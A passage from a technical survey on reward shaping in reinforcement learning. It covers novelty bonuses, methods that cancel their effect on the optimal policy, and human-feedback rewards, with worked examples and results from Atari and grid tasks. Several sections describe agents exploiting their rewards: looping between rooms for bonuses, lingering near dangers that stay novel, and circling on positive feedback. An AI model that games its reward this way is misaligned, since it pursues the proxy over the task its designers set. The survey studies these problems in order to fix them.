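max(w(s′) − c·w(s), 0) if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise,

where c is a constant and w is a lifelong measure of novelty. The agent therefore earns a bonus for crossing from familiar into less familiar territory, once per episode. The first-visit condition resets with each episode, but w shrinks over training, so the bonus can fade. Some programs divide novelty bonuses by a running estimate of their typical size, which can counteract the fading.

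Never Give Up, from Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, stores a vector for every observation in the current episode and empties this memory when the episode ends. Its episodic bonus approximates 1/√n, but n is a sum of similarities between the new vector and its nearest neighbours in memory. The similarity is

K = ε/(d²/d_m² + ε),

where d is the distance between the vectors, d_m² is a running average of squared distances to the k-th nearest neighbour, and ε is 0.001. An identical vector counts as one visit, and one at the typical distance counts as about a thousandth of a visit. The method then multiplies the bonus by a lifelong novelty factor, which it keeps between 1 and 5. Because the factor can't fall below 1, a place that the agent has visited thousands of times still earns the full episodic bonus in a new episode.

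The next table applies these forms to room C with a weight of 0.5, for an agent that remembers its visits.

| Bonus for the n-th visit to C | Best number of visits | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for the first visit in an episode | 1 in every episode | 0.729 in every episode |
| 0.5/n within the episode, as in E3B | 2 in every episode | 0.590 in every episode |
| 0.5/√n within the episode, as in Never Give Up | 8 in every episode | 0.167 in every episode |
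| 0.5/√n over all of training | 8 in the first episode, then none | 0.167 once, then 0.9 |

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues recognised that their bonus would permanently influence the agent's policy, so they trained one network to represent 32 policies with different weights on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3, and used the one with weight 0 to play for score. They also gave the network a memory and fed it the previous bonus, since the bonus depends on what happened earlier in the episode.

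The episodic part is essential to several of these methods. Henaff and colleagues removed it from NovelD and two similar methods, RIDE and AGAC, in a small grid task, and all three stopped learning. NovelD also failed in MiniHack, a set of tasks built on a dungeon game, when it compared whole observations, because these included a clock that made every observation count as a first visit. It solved one of two test tasks when it counted only the agent's position, and the other when it counted only the game's text messages.

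### When each kind of bonus finds the goal

In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared a lifelong 1/√n bonus with a first-visit bonus in MiniHack. In their main task, the agent crosses a series of rooms to a goal, and touching a lava wall ends the episode. The table gives average rewards over five training runs. "Product" is the first-visit bonus multiplied by the lifelong one.

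| Task | What the program counts | Number of maps | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms | positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| Lava rooms | positions | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| Lava rooms | positions | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| Lava rooms | positions | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| Lava rooms | positions | new map each episode | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
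| Key and door | messages | new map each episode | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Lava rooms | messages | new map each episode | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

A novelty bonus based on lifelong counts of positions fails when the maps vary, because the agent may use up the bonus for a corner of the grid before it sees a map whose goal is there. Counting messages avoids this problem, because a message that a door has opened indicates progress on every map.

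The corridor task shows the opposite weakness. Suppose an episode is just long enough to walk down one of M corridors, and only one leads to a reward. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, however often the agent has tried it, so the agent has a 1 in M chance of settling on the right one. A lifelong bonus runs out in each dead end, which pushes the agent to try another corridor. The episodic result in the table varied widely between runs, so the average of 0.10 is rough.

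These results are about whether agents find the goal at all. Agents without a bonus earned almost no reward in any task, so even a bonus that causes some detours can be a large improvement.

The same study combined E3B with several lifelong bonuses on 16 MiniHack tasks. Adding a lifelong bonus gave no meaningful improvement, but multiplying E3B by one of two lifelong bonuses did. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the lifelong part of a sum shrinks during training while the episodic part does not, so the episodic part increasingly dominates. A product is also better for the final policy, because the whole bonus fades as its lifelong part does. In the four-state task, multiplying a first-visit bonus by a lifelong 0.5/√n leads to one detour in each of the first eight episodes and none afterwards.

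### Novelty that never runs out

Many lifelong bonuses use prediction error instead of a count. A network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent gets a larger bonus when the prediction is worse. Errors usually shrink as the network sees more examples, but Burda and colleagues note that they can stay large if the outcome is random, the network lacks information or capacity, or its training fails. In the noisy-TV problem, an agent could stay in front of a television that shows static because it can never predict the next image.

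Even a lifelong prediction-error bonus may never fade. Suppose room C contains a coin that shows 0 or 1 at random each time the agent enters. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every visit. If the bonus equals this error, it stays above 0.171, and walking between S and C forever is optimal.

Burda and colleagues saw this in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway can't predict whether its next step will take it into the next room. The agent with a prediction-error bonus moved back and forth between two rooms.

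Their alternative, random network distillation (RND), changes what the network has to predict. One network has random weights that never change, and a second learns to reproduce its output for each observation the agent sees. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, and NovelD uses the same quantity for w. The correct output is a fixed function of the observation, so randomness in the next step no longer keeps the error high. In the coin example, the second network soon learns the output for both faces, and the bonus disappears.

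RND still fails if the random part of the observation is new each time. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze in which every piece of wall changes colour at random on every step. The RND agent learned not to walk into walls, which would end the episode, but it didn't explore, because moving between two squares was enough to produce new colour patterns. The Never Give Up agent, whose learned vectors mostly leave out the colours, searched one branch of the maze after another.

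Dangerous places can also keep their novelty for a long time. Once the RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that such situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a version of the noisy-TV problem and an example of a bonus that changes the optimal policy. The behaviour alone doesn't establish that the optimal policy changed, because the agent started it after running out of rewards it knew how to reach and may just have failed to find the next one.

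How training treats the end of a game also affects how much risk the agent takes. If novelty after a "game over" doesn't count, an agent that dies loses all the bonuses it could still have collected, which encourages caution. Burda and colleagues therefore let the return from novelty continue into the next game, but stopped the return from the score. This led agents trained on novelty alone to explore more rooms. Letting the score's return continue as well could have encouraged an agent to collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

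### What bonuses did to Atari scores

On Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues report an average score of 8,152 with RND, 2,497 with no bonus and 400 with the prediction-error bonus. The average human score is 4,753. RND also raised the score from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye and from 0 to 1,859 on Venture, but it made little difference on Gravitar, Pitfall! and Solaris.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2019) tested whether such gains come from the bonuses or from other differences between agents. They added several lifelong bonuses to the same learning algorithm and trained each agent on 200 million frames. They compared these agents with one that explores by occasionally taking a random action.

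The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where an older method based on estimated visit counts scored highest, at about 5,000 points. On five of the six hard exploration games, they did no better than occasional random actions, and on Gravitar they did clearly worse. On a second set of mostly easy games, the count-based bonus lowered the score in every game except Seaquest, while RND and another prediction-error bonus did about as well as occasional random actions.

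Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, so some of the harm may come from weights that were too large for other games. They also left out parts of the original RND method that improve its results. The most consistent method in their comparison was NoisyNets, which adds noise to the agent's network and leaves the reward unchanged.

Never Give Up's experiments compare lifelong and episodic bonuses more directly. The table gives average scores over three runs. The first three columns use a single policy, and the last uses the 32-policy agent, which also includes the lifelong factor and plays with a bonus weight of 0.

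| Game | No bonus | Lifelong bonus (RND) | Episodic bonus only | 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.7 | −8.1 | 19.6 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 2,700 | 46 | 1,700 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 85,700 | 166,500 | 68,700 |
| Q*bert | 415,600 | 353,500 | 647,100 | 465,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 3,000 | 10,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 19,500 | 40,600 | 100,000 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | −0.5 | 15,200 | 8,400 |

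The episodic bonus ruined play in Pong and Venture, where the lifelong bonus did no harm. The single-policy agent still scored only −9.4 in Pong with the lifelong factor included. In Pitfall!, the episodic bonus produced the first positive scores by an agent that had no human demonstrations or other special help.

Pong is the strongest sign in these results that an episodic bonus changed the agent's objective for the worse. The 32-policy agent played almost perfectly with a bonus weight of 0, so the network was capable of playing well. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether bad play had the higher shaped return or the bonus disrupted learning. Training a policy with weight 0 also doesn't fully solve the problem. On Beam Rider, the 32-policy agent scored well below the agent with no bonus, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that sharing a network with the exploring policies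 interfered with its learning.

The effect of a bonus depends on the method as well as the game. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reported that prediction-error bonuses lowered the score on Q*bert, where Never Give Up's episodic bonus raised it by more than half. The predictor didn't adapt quickly enough to a dramatic change in the game, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus. Such a bonus barely distinguishes new states from familiar ones and works much like a constant reward on every step.

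### A task where an episodic bonus is harmless

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) proves that episodic bonuses do not change the optimal policy in one particular task. The agent sees a sequence of k symbols, one at a time, and then must reproduce it in reverse order. The screen stays the same while the agent answers, and the first mistake ends the episode. Each correct symbol earns 1/k, which the agent receives immediately in one version of the task and as a total at the end of the episode in the other.

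The bonus can be any nonnegative function of the observations so far in the episode, with any weight. In the version with immediate rewards, the optimal policies are the same with and without the bonus. In the version with a delayed reward, the proposition also requires γ > (k − 1)/k.

The proof compares two runs with the same sequence, one of which lasts longer because the agent gets more symbols right. Until the shorter run ends, the agent sees the same things and collects the same bonuses in both. After that, the longer run's total bonus cannot fall, because no bonus is negative. The task reward also increases with each correct symbol. A perfect answer therefore maximises both parts of the shaped return, and any policy that sometimes makes a mistake has a lower task return and no higher bonus.

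The condition on γ matters because a delayed reward can make failing early worthwhile. With k = 10 and γ = 0.8, a perfect answer is worth 0.8⁹, or about 0.134, when the agent starts to answer. Four correct symbols followed by a deliberate mistake are worth 0.8⁴ × 0.4, or about 0.164. Here the shorter episode earns more task reward but less bonus, so a large enough bonus can change the optimum. For k = 10, the proposition requires γ above 0.9. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the last symbol ends the episode whether it is right or wrong.

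The result holds exactly for E3B. NovelD also scores the observation that follows each action, which adds one term at the step where the two runs diverge. So for NovelD, the result holds only to within the weight times a single first-visit bonus.

The proof requires that the agent can't influence what it sees except by keeping the episode going, and that a longer episode always means a better answer. Neither condition holds in the four-state task. There, a first-visit bonus for C changes the optimal policy once it exceeds 0.171, even though the bonus is never negative and depends only on what the agent has seen in the episode. Malegaonkar and colleagues do not claim safety for tasks where the agent chooses where to go. In one such task, where the reward function already rewarded progress, E3B lowered the average success rate from 0.486 to 0.386.

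## Methods that take the bonus back

A designer can rarely prove in advance that a novelty bonus is harmless in a particular task. Several methods therefore accept almost any bonus and remove its effect on the optimal policy during training. Some gradually reduce the bonus to zero, while others subtract it later in the same episode.

### Fading the bonus out

Behboudian and colleagues leave the reward alone and bias the agent's choices instead. In their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its action values Q from the task reward. It also learns a separate set of values, A, for the total advice or bonus it can expect. It then takes the action with the highest value of

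Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a).

The designer chooses a number K. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/K after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent follows Q, which never included the bonus. The guarantee holds for any bonus, but Q needs enough further training to converge.

Suppose the four-state task gives a bonus of 0.5 for every visit to C. With accurate values, the agent prefers C until ξ falls below 0.171/0.5, or about 0.34. If K is 100, that takes 66 episodes.

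The PIES agent converged to the optimal policy on the two-by-two grid where a bad expert rewarded moves away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than an unshaped agent on the 20 × 20 grid and on cart-pole. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned K separately for each test, and the best values on the small grid were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose K that way.

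### Repaying everything on the last step

Forbes and colleagues keep the bonus at full strength and cancel it at the end of each episode. They call the method potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). Let an episode have N steps, numbered 0 to N − 1, with a bonus F_n on step n. The agent receives each bonus as usual until the last step. There it receives an amount P that brings the discounted total to zero:

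F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(N−2) F_(N−2) + γ^(N−1) P = 0.

Dividing by γ^(N−1) gives

P = −[γ^(1−N) F₀ + γ^(2−N) F₁ + … + γ^(−1) F_(N−2)].

The program multiplies the bonus from step n by γ^(n+1−N), which divides it by γ once for every step between the bonus and its repayment.

On the detour S, C, S, M, G, the agent receives a bonus of 0.5 on step 0 and loses it on step 3. The deduction is 0.5/0.9³ = 0.5/0.729, or about 0.686, so the last step gives 1 − 0.686 = 0.314. The shaped return is 0.5 + 0.729 × 0.314 = 0.729, the same as the true return.

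In its summary of PBIM, a later paper by Forbes and colleagues gives the exponent as n − N, which divides by γ one time too many. With that exponent, the amount taken back would be 0.762 and the shaped return 0.673, so the agent would receive a net penalty for having explored. Another formula in the same paper has the correct exponent.

The repayment also has to leave later choices unaffected. After t steps, future bonuses cancel against their own repayments, and what remains is the debt for past bonuses,

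−[γ^(−t) F₀ + γ^(1−t) F₁ + … + γ^(−1) F_(t−1)].

An agent that has returned to S after one visit to C has 0.5/0.81 = 0.617 deducted from its return, whatever it does next. Going to M is then worth 0.9 − 0.617 = 0.283 and going back to C is worth 0.729 − 0.617 = 0.112, so the difference is still 0.171.

### What the repayment assumes

This argument holds only if later actions can't change the bonuses already in the debt. Suppose a program computes bonuses after the episode and gives 0.5 for the first visit to C only if the agent then goes straight to M. At its second choice in S, the agent can no longer gain from that bonus, which belongs to an earlier step, but going to M still creates the debt. Going to M is therefore worth 0.283, while a second detour avoids the debt and is worth 0.729, so the agent takes the detour even though it is useless. Forbes and colleagues name empowerment as the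 main novelty-like bonus that breaks this condition. Empowerment rewards states according to how much the agent's later actions can influence what happens.

These methods also require the episode to end. An agent that walks between S and C forever collects 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63, in bonuses and never reaches the step where the method would take them back. If the episode has a time limit, the program must take the bonuses back at the cut-off.

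As with other potentials that depend on history, the agent also needs to keep track of how much bonus has yet to be taken back, or it may wrongly prefer the detour.

Most novelty bonuses are positive, which creates a further problem. The agent receives small rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end, when the bonuses are taken back, so it may learn to avoid the states where episodes end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues' normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before calculating how much to take back. This makes the expected shaping reward about zero on every step, including the last.

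### Choosing how long to wait

In a follow-up paper, Forbes and colleagues let the designer choose when the agent repays. Their generalised reward matching (GRM) uses a number m(t, i), the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays on step t. The shaping reward becomes

F_t − [γ^(−t) F₀ m(t, 0) + γ^(1−t) F₁ m(t, 1) + … + F_t m(t, t)].

The shares of each bonus that are taken back must add up to 1, and no share can be taken back before the agent receives the bonus. As with PBIM, later actions must not change earlier bonuses. Under these conditions, GRM covers exactly the same shaping rewards as the potential-based forms that satisfy the team's condition for preserving the optimal policy in episodes.

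The simplest version takes back each bonus after D steps, or on the last step of the episode if that comes sooner. The table shows the rewards for each move of the detour.

| Method | S to C | C to S | S to M | M to G | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.229 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 0.5 | −0.556 | 0 | 1 | 0.729 |
| GRM, D = 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.617 | 1 | 0.729 |
| PBIM | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.314 | 0.729 |

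With D = 1, the method takes back the bonus for C as the agent leaves, exactly as if C had a potential of 0.5/0.9. With D = 0, the bonus disappears. The published proof covers episodes that end, but a fixed D would also work in a run that never ends, because the method takes back every bonus D steps later.

Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in waiting to take the bonus back, because an agent that quickly learns the bonus is worthless may stop exploring before it finds the goal.

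### Results on small grids

Both papers tested the corrections in an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a position, with or without the key, in the current episode. If the agent is next to the goal, waiting one step reduces the discounted goal reward by 1 − γ and adds a bonus of α/(n + 1). With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting is worthwhile until the agent has spent four steps on that square, but with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99 it is never worthwhile.

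The table gives the number of training steps before each agent reliably reached the goal, and its average episode length at the end of training.

| Reward | Training steps, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Episode length | Training steps, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
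| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.39 million | 36.2 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 8.71 million | 36.9 | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

With the stronger bonus, the agent trained on the plain bonus took 62 steps per episode, while GRM agents took 36 to 38, as we would expect if the plain bonus makes waiting optimal. The agent trained with normalised PBIM took 51 steps, so it had not found the optimal policy, even though normalised PBIM leaves that policy unchanged. A delay of 10 steps gave the most consistent results.

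These results seem to come from one training run per setting, with 16 copies of the environment in parallel. The significance tests compare episodes within those runs, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The agent without a bonus learned the task in one setting and failed completely in the other, although for that agent the two settings differed only in γ.

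The team also tested agents on a small cliff-walking grid where no bonus was needed. They used the RND novelty bonus and made its network learn slowly so that the bonus would last. Without a bonus, the agent learned the best route in about 500 episodes. With plain RND, it took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards during training. In final tests, only the agent without a bonus and the two GRM agents with D = 1 consistently took the shortest route.

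In the first paper's test on a longer cliff, agents with normalised PBIM earned more than agents without a bonus, but none of the agents settled on a stable policy. In the follow-up, agents trained for 10,000 episodes, and the one without a bonus finished among the best.

### Changing the bonus only where it would reverse a choice

PBIM and GRM cancel the whole bonus, although part of it may be harmless. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, by Forbes and colleagues, introduces a method called ADOPS that removes only the harmful part. Write Q_E and V_E for values under the task reward, and Q_I and V_I for values under the bonus. The optimal policies stay the same if two conditions hold in every state:

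- all policies that are optimal for the task have the same total value, V_E + V_I;
- every action that is suboptimal for the task has Q_E + Q_I below that total.

ADOPS adds a correction F₂ to the bonus F. For an action that is suboptimal for the task, the correction is

F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε),

where ε is a tiny positive number. For an optimal action, it is

F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F).

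The ideal version uses the optimal task values and sets V_I to the largest bonus total an agent can collect while acting optimally for the task. In the four-state task, that total is 0 because the straight route never enters C. If the bonus for C is 0.5, the correction is 0.9 − 0.729 − 0.5 − ε, or about −0.329. The agent receives just under 0.171 for entering C, the largest bonus that doesn't make the detour optimal. If the bonus is only 0.1, the correction is 0 and the agent receives the full bonus.

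After the PBIM or GRM correction, the future shaping total no longer depends on what the agent does next. Forbes and colleagues use this to prove that some signals can't take a potential-based form even though they don't change which policy is optimal. F = R is one example, because the total of R depends on the agent's actions in any task where they matter. PBIM would cancel this useful signal and the 0.1 bonus for C, while ideal ADOPS would leave both unchanged.

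The optimal values are unknown during training, so the practical version uses the values of the agent's current policy instead. Two networks, called critics, estimate these values by predicting future task rewards and future bonuses. The method treats an action as good if Q_E is at least V_E under the current policy.

This can leave a looping agent with no incentive to stop. Suppose the bonus for C is 0.5 and the agent always goes there. Its task value at S is 0 and its bonus value is 2.63. Going to M would gain 0.9 in task reward but lose 2.63 in bonuses, so ADOPS adds 1.73 to that move, which makes the two choices equal. But if the agent goes to M even occasionally, ADOPS cuts the bonus for C and M becomes strictly better.

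The proof assumes that training never settles on an unstable policy. A policy is unstable if, in some state, another action is at least as good as the one it chooses and becomes strictly better once the policy switches to it in that state. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learner that tries nearby alternatives will avoid settling on such a policy. The proof also uses exact values, so a critic that estimates them poorly can weaken the protection. It does not require the episode to end or earlier bonuses to be independent of later actions.

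### The test on Montezuma's Revenge

The same team compared the corrections on Montezuma's Revenge, using RND as the bonus. The original RND experiments limited each reward to 1, which can itself change the optimal policy because 1,000 points and 2,000 points then count the same. The team instead divided game scores by 1,000.

They also tested a variant called ADOPES, which increases the weight on the ADOPS correction from 0 to 1 during training because the critics are inaccurate at first. The table compares average game scores with those of plain RND, which they ran 20 times.

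| Method | Runs | Result compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | never scored |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 10 | lower, p = 0.009 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 | lower, p = 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | lower, p = 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, no p-value reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher, p = 0.038 |
| ADOPES, half the bonus | 20 | higher, no p-value reported |

None of the earlier corrections beat the plain novelty bonus. PBIM failed because episodes could last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99. To cancel a bonus of 1 given at the start of such an episode, PBIM has to subtract about 4 × 10¹⁹ at the end. The experiments produced penalties of roughly this size, and the agents soon stopped moving. In DoorKey, with at most 640 steps and γ = 0.995, the corresponding penalty is at most about 25. Single GRM runs with different delays also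 did better when the delay was short.

PIES did well early on, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. The experiment used a modified version that shrinks the bonus in the reward itself, so it doesn't directly test the original method. But it does illustrate how removing a bonus can hurt performance if the agent still depends on it.

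All three ADOPS versions beat PIES by a clear margin, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that they beat plain RND is not strong, because the p-value was 0.038 for the best of the three versions and the team did not tune the weight on plain RND's bonus. ADOPES learned faster with half the bonus, so plain RND might also have done better with a smaller weight.

### Adjusting the weight automatically

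Other methods keep the bonus and try to limit how much task return the agent loses because of it. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) consider only policies that earn the highest possible task return and, among these, look for the one with the highest total of task reward and bonus. An agent that solved this problem exactly would lose no task return.

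The best possible return is unknown, so their algorithm, EIPO, trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The mixed policy maximises

(1 + α) × task return + bonus return.

The algorithm raises α when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy and lowers it when the mixed policy earns more. With a bonus of 0.5 for C, the straight route becomes optimal once (1 + α) × 0.171 exceeds 0.5, or when α passes 1.92. Each policy also learns from the other's experience to reduce the data needed, which works only if the two behave similarly.

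Forbes and colleagues point out that, in practice, EIPO does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. If neither policy has found the goal, their task returns are equal, so α does not change.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. Across the games, they estimated that EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating an agent without a bonus, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.67. Plain RND's probability of beating that agent was 0.49, no better than chance. EIPO's probability of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule was 0.59. In most games α rose during training. In some it fell, which means the algorithm increased the relative weight of the bonus late in training. EIPO's advantage was less consistent with a different novelty bonus, possibly because EIPO's settings suited RND.

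### Training a separate policy without the bonus

Training two learners on the same experience can remove the bias from non-zero terminal potentials, and it also works for novelty bonuses. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) trains the exploring policy on the task reward plus the bonus, and the final policy on the task reward alone. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead trains the exploring policy only on the bonus. That policy can adapt quickly as novelty fades, because only the final policy has to perform well on the task.

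The task policy can learn only from the data the exploring policy collects. If a large bonus keeps the exploring policy moving between S and C, that data never includes the goal.

Schäfer and colleagues compared the two arrangements on two kinds of task. In DeepSea, the agent crosses a grid to a goal in the far corner, so exploring mostly helps it solve the task. In Hallway, the agent should stop and stay at a goal partway along a corridor, but a novelty bonus rewards it for continuing. The table gives average returns over training, across five runs, with the same learning algorithm and count-based bonus.

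| Task | One policy | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 × 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| DeepSea, 20 × 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, 10 cells before the goal and 10 after | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hallway, 20 before and 20 after | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hallway, 30 before and 30 after | −0.06 | 0.22 |

Separate policies helped in the longer hallways, where the bonus conflicts with the task, but did worse in these two DeepSea tasks. In some other comparisons, they needed up to 40% fewer episodes to reach high returns. They were also generally less harmed by badly chosen bonus weights.

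Schäfer and colleagues attribute the unstable results to differences between the task policy and the exploring policy. Their algorithm corrects for these differences by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. The ratio becomes very large when the task policy favours an action that the exploring policy rarely takes. Adding a penalty that kept the policies similar made the results more stable in the two tasks where they tried it.

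Such a penalty may also limit exploration. Chen and colleagues tested a version with RND that kept the exploring policy close to the task policy. On the games where plain RND beat the agent without a bonus, this version's average score, scaled relative to that agent's, was 1.54, compared with 385 for plain RND and 436 for EIPO. The confidence intervals for RND and EIPO are very wide, but their lower ends are above 80.

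## Feedback from human trainers

A designer who can't write a good shaping reward by hand can ask a person to watch the agent and react. Usually the trainer presses one key for approval, counted as +1, and another for disapproval, counted as −1. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, use a method called TAMER, which allows for the trainer's reaction time by crediting each press to what the agent was doing a fraction of a second earlier. A model then learns to predict the feedback for any state and action, and its prediction, Ĥ(s, a), provides a reward on every step, even when the trainer presses nothing. Adding this prediction to the task reward R with weight λ gives R + λĤ.

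Single actions can be hard to judge. A small change in a car's speed means little, but a series of them may be dangerous. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, therefore ask for feedback on stretches of behaviour. In their method, ITERS, the agent trains for a while and the program shows the user its ten best episodes. The user marks unwanted stretches and explains what was wrong with them. The program keeps the part that matters, randomises the rest to produce thousands of similar examples, and trains a network R_s to predict how often the user has marked a given stretch. In the next round of training, the reward on step t is

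R(s_t, a_t) + λR_s(the most recent steps, up to and including t).

R_s counts complaints. The published formula adds it, but the text describes a penalty that grows with each complaint, so R_s must be subtracted.

### When the task reward is wrong

ITERS is meant for cases where R itself is wrong. In one test, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step forward, but turning on the spot has no penalty. From two or more squares away, walking to the goal has a negative return and turning forever has a return of 0, so the agent turns. Potential-based shaping would not help here because it would keep turning forever optimal, so the feedback has to change which policy is optimal.

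| Task | What the task reward leaves out | Best λ tested | Stretches marked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | a penalty for turning | 0.1 | 3 |
| Motorway driving | a penalty for changing lanes | 2 | 123 |
| Stock management | the cost of deliveries | 0.5 | 4.3 |

With these weights, the agents eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward, though for driving the comparison covers only the number of lane changes. Smaller weights were often too weak. On the grid, a weight of 0.2 worked worse than 0.1, perhaps because the penalty also applied to good actions.

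A program marked the stretches by a fixed rule, so these tests involved no human inconsistency or mistakes. The formula doesn't distinguish justified complaints from mistaken ones. If R had been right, the same term could have made a wrong policy optimal instead of the correct one.

### Positive circuits

Human trainers tend to approve more than they disapprove. Knox and Stone reviewed feedback from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive the car in Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative feedback, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers' feedback was still positive overall.

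If a trainer gives 1 for each step towards a goal and 0 for each step back, an agent that steps back and forth forever gets a discounted return of about 50 at γ = 0.99, as it did with the naive bonus on Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. Feedback was the agent's only reward in their experiments, so this was not strictly shaping, but adding the feedback to a task reward can create the same loops.

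The first experiment used models of the feedback given by 19 Mountain Car trainers. New agents learned from each model for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents also collected more predicted feedback as they got worse at the task, as would happen if the feedback had changed which policy was optimal. However, the trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that also considered future feedback.

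A second experiment tested this with live training. Participants recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot used one of five discount factors (γ), and training stopped after five arrivals at the goal or 300 steps. The program recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, so the robot's behaviour was close to optimal for the feedback it had received so far. After exclusions, there were 10 trainers for γ = 0, 8 for 0.7, 10 for 0.9, 7 for 0.99 and 7 for 1.

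The number of robots that reached the goal five times fell steadily as γ rose. The difference was clear between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), weaker between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), and not significant between 0 and 0.7. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had the highest ratios of positive to negative feedback. Some trainers adapted their feedback. At γ = 0 all trainers gave mostly positive feedback, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative feedback, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive circuit. Those 35 robots did not necessarily circle in training, because a circuit is certain to beat finishing only at γ = 1.

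### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the episode. Feedback the robot received after reaching the goal therefore still counted towards the value of reaching it. In the example above, a robot that keeps going to the goal now earns 1 on every step, for a total of 100, which is more than the 50 it would earn by stepping back and forth.

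This time the five groups had 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 trainers. Performance was similar for every γ below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. When the experimenters blocked the best route after training, 9 of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. A robot that maximizes only immediate feedback learns which moves the trainer liked, but it can't work out a new route from them.

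The continuing version depends on a learner that can find its optimum. In another experiment, Knox and Stone used a planner that mostly updated squares near the robot. All estimates started at 0 and most feedback was positive, so familiar squares looked better than unexplored ones. The median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. The optimum was good, unlike in the episodic version, but the learner failed to find it.

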